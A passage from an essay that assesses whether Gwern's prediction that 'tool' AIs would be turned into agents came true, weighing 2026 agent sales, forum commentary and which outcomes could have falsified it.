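The low prices of 2026 also affect the result. If sales below cost had a 30% chance under "curiosity", they would only double the odds of "demand", and its final probability would be 68% instead of 81%. If hardly anyone had paid for agents after five years, the calculation would have gone against Gwern, lowering the probability of "demand" to 33%.

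Sales in 2026 are evidence of whether the demand exists, but not of why OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021. Researchers may well have built the first agents out of interest and found out later that other people wanted them.

### Could the prediction have failed?

A prediction gets credit only if it could have turned out wrong, and Gwern's essay allows exceptions that make its prediction hard to prove wrong. One reader who worked in high-frequency trading agreed with the essay but did not think it made very strong claims. This reader pointed out that there is a lot of room between software that only gives advice and software that is fully autonomous. Trading programs are among the most autonomous in use, yet their owners tightly limit what they can do. The reader expected autonomy to increase smoothly as systems proved capable and safe, which is compatible with nearly everything that has happened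 since.

Some of Gwern's supporters have made the claim even weaker. *AGI isn’t just a technology* predicted that people would add agency to language models and that this would help to some degree, "maybe huge, maybe so tiny it’s essentially not used". If agents that hardly anyone uses would confirm the prediction, it is hard to see what would refute it.

In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, posted eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, someone asked who had been right. One commenter gave Karnofsky credit for more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. The commenter assumed they were doing so for the economic value, but curiosity would have produced much the same rush in 2023.

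For comparison, a participant in another forum debate gave a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, the participant gave an 85% chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A critic objected that "tool-like" was the whole disagreement and that nobody knew how to measure it. The forecaster answered that people who can't say what they expect to see can't learn from what happens, and suggested asking a panel of researchers to rate how tool-like the system was.

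That would have worked for Gwern's prediction too. In 2016 he could have named a year and a panel, and asked whether the most widely used AI products would mostly advise people or mostly act for them. A forecast of "mostly act" would have been wrong for 2022 and probably for 2026, because many more people use chatbots than agents. A forecast that large companies would be selling agents to the public by 2026 would have been right.

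Several results would have counted against the essay even without a date:

- Users go back to advice after trying an agent that is about as reliable and costs about the same.
- Companies drop their agents once investors stop paying for the losses, while their chatbots survive.
- Models that receive well-chosen information from a fixed program keep beating models that search for themselves, including on long searches and after training.
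- Firms keep a person approving every cheap, reversible action long after errors have become rare, although no law requires it.

The third has already happened in a limited way, with small models and short tasks. Many Operator users asked only for information, which hints at the first, though Gwern's exception for agents considerably worse than tools may well cover an agent as unreliable as Operator.
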